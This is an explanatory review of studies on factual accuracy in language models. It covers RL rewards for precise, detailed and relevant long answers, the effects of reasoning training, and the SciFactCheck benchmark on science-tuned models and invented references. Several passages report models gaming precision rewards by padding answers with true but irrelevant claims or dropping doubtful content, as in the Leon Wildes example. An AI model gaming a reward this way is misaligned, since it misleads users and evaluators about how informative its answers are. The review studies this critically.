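VeriScore counted the claims again, with different checking models from those used in training. The win rate comes from GPT-4o's comparisons of each answer with the starting model's answer.

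### What each reward produced

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
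| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With a reward for precision alone, the model made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones, but GPT-4o usually preferred the starting model's answers. Adding a reward for detail further raised precision and the number of supported claims, but the trained model's win rate against the starting model fell to 36.9%. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had added true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

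The paper's main model replaces the detail term in the reward with the relevance term, which raised the win rate to 54.4%. A model trained with all three terms and a heavy weight on detail made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but its win rate was below 50% again.

All five rewards produced what Tian and colleagues call a strict improvement, with more correct claims and fewer wrong ones. GPT-4o still judged the starting model better than three of the five trained models. A model can achieve a strict improvement by dropping doubtful claims and adding safe ones that don't help the reader.

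The main model's precision rose by 23.1 points and its average number of supported claims by 23%. (The paper's figures for the six individual test sets imply a starting average of 24.1 supported claims, not 23.5, which would make the gain in supported claims about 20%.) The SFT stage produced almost half of the precision gain but cut supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then raised both. DPO after the same SFT stage reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons.

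The number of supported claims hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA, but on Factory-Hard it rose from 7.8 to 20.2, and precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%. Factory-Hard was the only test set on which the main model lost more comparisons than it won. The reward did not supply any facts about these subjects, so the extra claims may have come from facts the model had already learned but not written at first, or some may have been padding.

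### An invented example: the lighthouse keeper

Suppose someone asks who Elin Varga was, and the model answers:

> Elin Varga was a lighthouse keeper on the island of Sorn. She was born in 1861, kept the light for thirty years and retired in 1902.

That makes five claims. Say the birth year and the length of service are wrong. A second model gives the same answer and continues:

> Lighthouses help ships avoid dangerous coasts. Keepers once lit the lamps by hand. Many lighthouses used Fresnel lenses, which focus light into a beam. Most lighthouses now run automatically.

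| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Precision | F / (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 3 | 2 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Padded answer | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.73 |

Precision has risen by 20 points, although both errors are still there and the reader has learned nothing more about Varga. The relevance term does not necessarily prevent this. In the main model μ was 0.1, so the short answer would get a reward of 0.60 if the judge approved it, while the padded answer would get 0.73 even if the judge rejected it. It would take two added facts to make up for losing the judge's approval.

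The model can do even better by leaving out nearly everything about the person. In an early experiment, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Amatya and colleagues examined a reward with the same terms for factuality and relevance, and found that the relevance term contributed little. The reward rose with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but do not address the prompt. For every method they tested that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler, so this reward is not its only source.

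In the Meta paper, the tuned model's sample answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York shows a milder kind of padding. The starting model had invented a founder and a deadly riot, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The tuned model dropped these errors and correctly dated the hospital to 1736, but it gave the date twice and added that being a teaching hospital underscores Bellevue's importance in medical education. Its answer is much more accurate, but less informative than its length suggests.

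### The relevance judge and accuracy

Counting claims does not measure their relevance to the question, so relevance has to be judged separately. In this study, a language model judged it in both training and the test by choosing the better of two whole answers. Its choice can therefore depend on style as well as relevance.

Other results in the same paper show that such a choice may depend little on accuracy. The researchers compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with ordinary chat models from the same developers. GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model QwQ 32B to Qwen 2.5 32B in 68% of comparisons, although QwQ's precision was 38.3% and Qwen's was 51.4%. QwQ made more supported claims than Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 made fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3 and had lower precision, but it still won 55% of comparisons.

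A win rate of 54.4% is therefore reasonable evidence that the tuned model's answers had not become useless, but weak evidence that they were relevant throughout. Nobody checked the facts or the relevance by hand, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead has a language model label each answer as relevant or not. This narrower question reduces the influence of style but may not eliminate it.

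### Rewarding only answers without errors

Another solution is to give no partial credit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) retrieved web documents for each prompt and used a language model to check the answer against them. The answer got a reward of 1 if the model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any. The padded answer about Varga would get 0 if the documents contained her correct birth year, however many facts about lighthouses it included.

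They started from Qwen3 8B and compared this reward with two others, VeriScore and a language model's rating of the answer's overall quality. The hallucination rate here is the share of claims that are unsupported, averaged over biographies and WildHalu.

| Reward | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0% |
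| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Rewarding overall quality made the model less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The VeriScore reward made the model much more accurate, but its answers became vaguer and the AlpacaEval judge preferred them less often. The all-or-nothing reward gave the lowest hallucination rate with almost no loss of preference. Under this reward, the model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, losing about three quarters of their wrong claims, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

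A weakness of this reward is that each additional claim is another chance to lose the whole reward. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a 10-claim answer has no errors 60% of the time, and a 20-claim answer only 36% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers.

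The reward also does not penalize made-up claims that no document contradicts. Song and colleagues found that search results rarely contradict a claim outright, so a made-up detail about an obscure person would often pass. However, the test counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it, so this loophole does not explain the measured improvement.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) closed the loophole by requiring support for every claim, and they subtracted up to 0.2 for answers with too little information. On 100 biography prompts, Qwen3 4B's precision rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while its average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Its correct claims per prompt therefore rose from about 4.8 to 6.1, even though the tuned model refused around 30% of the prompts. For their other model, MiMo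 7B, correct claims per prompt fell from about 3.8 to 3.1. The penalty for thin answers evidently did not stop either model from writing less.

### A checklist of facts and a label for each step

Relevance is easier to measure if the researchers decide in advance which facts a good answer should contain. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per prompt from the base model and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They turned the supported claims into a checklist, leaving out duplicates and unimportant items. One part of the reward is then

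recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

where each term counts the items on the checklist that the new answer states correctly, contradicts or leaves out. Facts about lighthouses would not help here unless they were on the list. Because the list contains only facts that the base model has produced itself, the reward also avoids pushing the model to state things it doesn't know.

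The checklist doesn't cover everything the model writes, so a second model scores the truthfulness of every claim, and the reward includes the average score. A model could still raise this average by padding its answers with safe claims, so Li and colleagues add a length penalty and a small reward for general quality. They report that training on FActScore alone consistently improved precision but reduced recall, while their method achieved the best balance between them.

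*Only Say What You Know* trains models without reinforcement learning. Its method labels each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the training answers to keep only what the reliable steps support, and the model learns to imitate the rewritten answers. Smaller models then receive further training from a larger one. The final answers were 56 to 63% shorter than before.

That study also compared its method with the VeriScore and all-or-nothing rewards. These are the average VeriScores on five test sets:

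| Training | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Step labels, first stage | 69.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards helped Llama but made almost no difference to Qwen3 8B, which Chen and colleagues had improved so much. The choice of metric cannot explain this, because VeriScore has to rise if the number of correct claims stays the same and most of the wrong ones disappear. The all-or-nothing reward moved Qwen3 8B's score for biographies only from 39.9 to 40.1, so this retrained model must have behaved differently from Chen and colleagues' version. Its training prompts came from a different source, which may be part of the reason. As with Amatya and colleagues' attempts to reproduce earlier methods, the results were much less favourable when the developers of a rival method ran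 the comparison than in the original paper.

### Reinforcement learning aimed only at reasoning

Developers more often use reinforcement learning to improve mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Whether this makes models less accurate about facts is disputed, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence as divided. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 appear on both sides:

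| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct short answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA, correct short answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Six sets of long answers, precision | 55.0% | 44.7% |
| Six sets of long answers, supported claims | 30.7 | 27.0 |

The first two rows come from Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, and the others from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The two sets of results are compatible, because reasoning may help a model find one fact without stopping it from adding doubtful details to a long answer. But DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, and both studies compared R1 with the chat version, so the differences may come from other parts of the tuning.

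Yao and colleagues found that all four reasoning models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning did better than their ordinary counterparts on short questions. Only the GLM-4-Z1-32B comparison used the base model that the developers had started from. That model improved only slightly, from 8.4% to 9.0% on SimpleQA and from 68.1% to 70.8% on TriviaQA.

Three other models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so their scores before and after it can be compared directly. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 45.4% to 15.5% for MiMo 7B, from 54.5% to 34.4% for a model built on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 64.1% to 58.5% for one built on Qwen2.5 32B. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models failed to give answers they still knew. Yao and colleagues noticed that such models often got stuck repeating themselves or gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning.

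In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) tested six pairs of models, including V3 and R1, and reported that the reasoning models hallucinated more on TruthfulQA and two other tests. Four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating R1's reasoning and had no such reinforcement learning. Li and Ng read 200 cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning. They blame rewards based only on the final answer, and propose also rewarding the accuracy of each step.

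Atmakuru and Goyal (November 2026) tested that explanation more directly in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded them for correct final answers. A model might place Mount Everest in Arizona while reasoning, then correct itself and give the right answer. Training then makes the whole text more likely, including the mistake.

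The researchers collected such false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question. After the model was rewarded for an answer containing the false statement, it chose that statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. Whether the model had retracted the statement made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to abstain on these questions.

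Atmakuru and Goyal point out that a model may pick a false statement from a list but not write it in an answer. Accuracy on new questions also rose during training, by about 3% on TriviaQA. Their experiment therefore shows that models can learn their own mistakes this way, but not that the training made them less accurate overall. It used factual questions, so it doesn't show what happens after training on mathematics alone.

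*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained a model only on mathematics problems and found that it increasingly invented uses of software tools that were unavailable or unsuitable. The before-and-after comparison was controlled, but inventing a tool use is a different kind of error from misstating a fact.

Reinforcement learning need not harm factual recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct short answers and told them not to write their reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, while SFT left it at 29.5%. A language model graded the answers by meaning, so matching the reference wording can't explain the gain. The researchers also removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training data.

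The tuned models had not learned many new facts. Given 256 attempts, the starting model could usually produce the answers that the tuned model gave on its first attempt. On SimpleQA, where the starting models rarely produced a correct answer, accuracy stayed at around 4 or 5%.

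## Science models against the models they were built from: confident text and invented references

Developers also fine-tune models for a particular field, hoping that they will know its facts and handle its literature better. SciFactCheck, a benchmark from June 2026, tests whether this works for science. It compares seven science models with the general models it treats as their starting models, using the same 2,500 prompts. It concludes that the science models are less reliable on every type of hallucination tested, and that they sound more assertive while being less confident internally. The results for invented references support this conclusion well, but the other results vary considerably between pairs of models.

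### A paragraph, then a list of references

Each prompt names a concept, such as silver nanoparticles or the gig economy. The prompts cover 500 concepts from each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Most of the concepts come from survey papers, which review the research on a topic. The arts and humanities concepts come from an online encyclopedia of philosophy.

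The model first writes a 200-word paragraph from memory, with only factual claims and no mention of particular studies. A second prompt asks for references that support the paragraph and gives two sample references to show the format. The researchers then apply five measures:

- **Survey support** is a version of FActScore that checks the paragraph's claims against the survey paper or encyclopedia article the concept came from.
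- **Web support** is VeriScore, which checks the claims against search results. The researchers could afford it for only three of the seven pairs.
- **Assertiveness** rates how certain the wording sounds, from 1 to 6.
- **Token confidence** is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the words and word fragments it wrote.
- **CiteVal** is the share of references that exist.

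For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

token confidence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A score of 0 would mean the model gave every token a probability of 100%, and −0.10 corresponds to a typical probability of about 90%. The score depends on phrasing as well as facts, so a model that knows a fact but could word it in several ways scores lower. The researchers use assertiveness and token confidence as signs of overclaiming, but acknowledge that nobody has fully established that these signs measure it.

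The last measure is the simplest:

CiteVal = valid references / all references in the list

A program extracts the title of each reference and looks it up in CrossRef, a registry where publishers record their publications. The reference counts as valid if CrossRef has a title at least 90% similar. If the reference includes a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, the DOI must also lead to that title.

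### Small differences between the two groups

The researchers first pooled the answers from nine general models and compared them with the answers from the seven science models. These are the median scores:

| Measure | General models | Science models | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey support | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
| Web support | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Assertiveness | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
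| Token confidence | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |
| CiteVal | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |

All five differences have p-values below 0.001, but they are small. Cohen's d measures their size by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.15 means a randomly chosen answer from the higher-scoring group scores higher than one from the other group about 54% of the time. The largest d, 0.36, raises this to only 60%.

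The p-values are low because the samples are large. Sixteen models each answering 2,500 prompts produce 40,000 paragraphs, enough to make a d of about 0.02 statistically significant if the paragraphs are independent.

### The seven pairs

The researchers also compared each science model with the general model it was built from, prompt by prompt. The table gives the effect sizes, with a plus sign where the science model scored higher.

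| General model → science model | Survey support | Assertiveness | Token confidence | CiteVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM | −0.24 | −0.18 | −1.50 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM | −0.28 | −0.09 | +0.28 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base | −0.30 | +0.53 | −1.80 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base | −0.26 | +0.15 | +1.44 | −0.51 |
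| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu | +0.02 | +0.31 | −1.35 | −0.39 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.89 | −0.49 |
| All models pooled | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

The share of valid references was lower in all seven science models than in the models they were built from. It fell from 0.274 to 0.164 for Qwen3 8B, for example, and from 0.400 to 0.327 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Survey support fell in five pairs and hardly changed in the two SciTulu pairs. The largest drop was again for Qwen3 8B, from 0.671 to 0.605. Web support fell from 0.594 to 0.549 for Qwen2.5 7B and hardly changed for Tulu 2 70B, but it rose from 0.604 to 0.629 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose survey support had fallen. The science models are therefore worse on every type of hallucination when the groups are pooled, but not in every pair.

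The claim about confidence fits the pairs less well. Average assertiveness rose in five pairs and fell in two, and the rise for Llama 3.1 8B was not statistically significant. Token confidence fell in four pairs and rose in three. Only Qwen3 8B and Tulu 2 7B clearly became both more assertive and less confident. The changes in assertiveness are also tiny on the six-point scale. The average for Qwen3 8B rose from 4.850 to 4.912, which a reader would probably not notice.

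Token confidence fell in all four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three with 14 billion or more. The pooled result does not show this pattern, though seven pairs are too few to establish that size is the reason for it.

### Why pooling changes the picture

The researchers compared the pooled groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the answers together to check whether one group tends to rank higher. For the pairs, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt, ranks these differences by size, and compares the positive ones with the negative ones. An obscure concept that lowers both models' scores therefore adds little noise to the paired test, but in the pooled test it spreads out the scores and makes a difference between the models harder to detect.

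Pooling also averages effects that point in opposite directions. Science models had slightly lower token confidence overall (d = 0.36), but one pair showed a fall of 1.80 and another a rise of 1.44.

The groups also contain different mixes of models. The general group includes the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which are not directly paired with any science model and had high median token confidence (−0.079 and −0.096). The average of the models' medians is −0.170 for the seven general models in the pairs and −0.182 for the science models, a gap of 0.012. Adding the two chat models raises the general average to −0.152 and makes the gap two and a half times as large, even though the paired models are the same.

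For references, the same two models have the opposite effect. Their median CiteVal scores were 0 and 0.133, which lowered the general group's scores. The average effect across the seven pairs is 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the pooled groups, so pooling probably made the most consistent result in the study look weaker than it was.

### Reference lists that look right

Invented references are easy to believe because they follow the same fixed format as real ones. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe how models combine real authors' names, plausible titles and well-known journals or conferences into references to papers that do not exist. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that 14% to 95% were invented, depending on the model.

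SciFactCheck checked 115 references generated by Llama 3.1 8B and SciTulu 7B by hand. Only 35 existed (the paper's other counts imply 34), and 25 of those were on the right topic. All ten irrelevant papers came from the arts and humanities. Six references included a DOI, but five of those DOIs did not exist and the other led to a different paper.

These 115 references are not a representative sample, because the researchers chose the highest- and lowest-scoring concepts in each field. Llama probably produced most of them, since it averaged 9.3 references per prompt across the whole benchmark, compared with 0.2 for SciTulu 7B. The check is therefore weak evidence about the effect of science tuning, but it does show that a list of references can look trustworthy when most of its entries are wrong.

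It also shows that the automatic check works, since CiteVal's verdict matched the human one for 90% of the references. CiteVal accepted eight that did not exist and rejected three that did. With a similarity threshold of 80% instead of 90%, it would have accepted 24 invented references, and about half of the list would have seemed real. The researchers chose the threshold using these same references, so the accuracy may be a little lower on new ones. But *GhostCite* uses the same threshold, and only 0.4% of the references it took from real papers had a best match of 90% or less.

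Checking a reference is much easier than checking most scientific claims, because you can type its title into a search engine and usually find out whether the paper exists. Even so, in Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

Automatic checks are less reliable when most references are real. Xu and colleagues ran their check on 2.2 million references from published papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month examining these and confirmed 739 were invalid, so about seven in ten flags were false alarms. A flag is far more likely to be right in a list that a model wrote from memory, where perhaps most of the entries are invented.

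### What CiteVal does not catch

CrossRef does not include every publication, so some real papers count as invented. Xu and colleagues found that no single database was complete, so their program also searches Google Scholar, a computer science database and the web.

A matching title can also hide other mistakes. If a reference has no DOI, CiteVal accepts a real title with the wrong authors, year or journal. *CiteCheck* (2026) compares these details with those of the real publication and labels each reference as exact or as having minor or major errors. Nature (2026) reports that a researcher named Cabanac learned of a reference that mixed real and false details. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint.

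CiteVal also does not test whether a paper supports the text that cites it. A model could get a perfect score by listing famous papers in the field after every paragraph, just as it can raise its factual precision by making safe but irrelevant claims.

As with biographies, the share of valid references doesn't show changes in how many a model gives. All seven science models gave fewer references than their general counterparts. Qwen3 8B averaged 12.5 per prompt and its science version 5.9. Multiplying these counts by the average CiteVal scores gives an estimate of 3.4 valid and 9.1 invalid references before tuning, and 1.0 valid and 4.9 invalid ones after. By this estimate, the science model invented fewer references, but the number of valid ones fell by a larger proportion.

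Some of the decline may come from prompts where the science model gave no references, which appear to count as zero. SciLitLLM 7B gave none for 230 of the 2,500 prompts, while Qwen2.5 7B gave none for only one. If those prompts did score zero, leaving them out would shrink that pair's drop in CiteVal from 3.8 points to 1.7. For Qwen3 32B, the drop would shrink only from 14 points to 11, so empty lists cannot explain the result in every pair.

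The two Tulu 2 7B models often copied the two sample references from the prompt, and the researchers did not count these copies. Much of the drop in that pair may therefore reflect a failure to follow the instruction rather than more invented references.

### How well the scores match human judgement

Claims in scientific prose are much harder to check than references. Ten annotators, two for each field, judged 958 claims from 50 concepts. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field, and two had doctorates. They first decided whether a claim was specific enough to check and then whether the survey paper or search results supported it.

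Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of judgements agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The chance figures in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Judgements compared | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
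| Two annotators | 72% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Web support and annotators | 69% | 58% | 0.27 |
| Survey support and annotators | 61% | 59% | 0.05 |

The annotators often disagreed about whether claims had support. They also disagreed about which claims were worth checking (κ = 0.29). Both thought they could check the claim that micropores are smaller than 2 nanometres, but they disagreed about the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for medical implants, which leaves out what the coatings are superior to. Agreement about support was highest in the life sciences (0.57) and close to chance in the arts and humanities (0.06).

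Web support seems to do nearly as well as a second annotator, but the comparison favours it. The annotators' main reference was the search results VeriScore had retrieved, so they and VeriScore were working from the same evidence. That evidence was sometimes poor; for the arts and humanities, VeriScore used Facebook more often than any other website.

Survey support is the only measure of claim accuracy available for all seven pairs, but it was barely better than chance at matching the annotators' verdicts. One reason is that a survey paper leaves out many true statements about its subject.

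The falls in survey support are still informative despite these errors. If the errors are random and affect both models equally, they mostly cancel out over 2,500 paragraphs and make a real difference look smaller. But a science model might lose points for mentioning true details that are missing from the survey paper. That could explain why OpenScholar did worse than Llama on survey support and better on web support, though the study didn't test this.

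The annotators checked only claims from GPT-4o-mini and Sonar, two commercial models that are not in any of the pairs. So the human check can't show whether the automatic scores are equally accurate for the general and science models.

### What each pair really compares

At best, these comparisons measure how further science training changes a finished chat model, not how fine-tuning changes a base model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Qwen2.5 Instruct, Tulu 2 and Qwen3 models had all been through instruction tuning already.

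Two pairs do not compare a model with the one it was built from. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the *SciLitLLM* models from the base version of Qwen2.5, while SciFactCheck compares them with the Instruct version. SciLitLLM and the Instruct version share a base model, but each had instruction tuning that the other lacked. SciLitLLM's lower scores may come from its science training, or from missing whatever Qwen's developers did to make the Instruct model more accurate.

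Li and colleagues compared SciLitLLM with its actual base model after further training on about 24 billion tokens, roughly half from textbooks and research papers and half from general text. On four tests of science knowledge, the 7B model's average rose from 56.2% to 58.8% and the 14B model's from 67.9% to 69.3%. These gains were measured before instruction tuning and on a different kind of test, so they don't contradict SciFactCheck. But they make it less likely that the science text itself reduced the model's science knowledge.

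The OpenScholar pair has another problem. Its developers built the model to answer from papers that a search system retrieves, but SciFactCheck tested it without that system. Without retrieval, a model has to give references from memory, and *OpenScholar* (2024) reports that GPT-4o invented 79% of its references in computer science and 95% in biomedicine under that condition. A low CiteVal score is a good reason for caution when using OpenScholar on its own, but it is weak evidence about the complete system. Even without retrieval, OpenScholar had the highest average CiteVal of the six science models other than SciTulu 7B.

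The SciTulu models are closer to a true before-and-after comparison. *SciRIFF* (2024) describes training them from Tulu 2 on science examples mixed with an equal number of general ones, to keep the model from forgetting how to follow other instructions. The science examples mostly ask the model to work with a supplied text, which reduces the need to memorise new facts. Either choice could explain why survey support hardly changed. SciFactCheck lists forgetting and training on unfamiliar facts among the possible causes of the declines elsewhere, but the models it compares differ in too many ways to test these explanations.

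### Medical models compared without pairs

An earlier result from medicine seems much stronger. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical models. The test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings of a general model with a medical one.

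*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) repeats these figures and attributes the gap to narrow training, which it says gives medical models strong expectations about their field and makes them worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The figures don't establish this, because the two groups differ in much more than medical training. The general group includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models in 2025, which scored 87.6% without special prompting. The medical group includes MedGemma, a far smaller open model, which scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. If a general model of MedGemma's size had scored 40%, the same results would suggest that medical training helped.

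Comparing each model with the one it was built from removes that uncertainty. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) did this for seven medical language models. The models in each pair had the same design and size, and differed only in the additional medical training. The researchers also chose the best prompt for each model separately, trying up to 110 combinations of format and example questions. SciFactCheck used the same prompts for every model, which can cause problems, as the copied references from the Tulu models show.

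To allow for chance, Jeong and colleagues recalculated the difference between the paired models on 10,000 resamples of the test questions. They counted a win or a loss only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. With three example questions in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an extended version of the study, adds questions about clinical notes. On those questions, the medical models won 26.7% and lost 56.7%.

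These results are consistent with the unpaired study's finding that medical training often fails to help and sometimes does harm. But ties were the most common outcome on the medical exam questions, which is unexpected given a 25-point gap between two groups of unrelated models. Jeong and colleagues scored multiple-choice and other closed questions, not free text, so their results can't show how much of the gap in hallucination comes from medical training.
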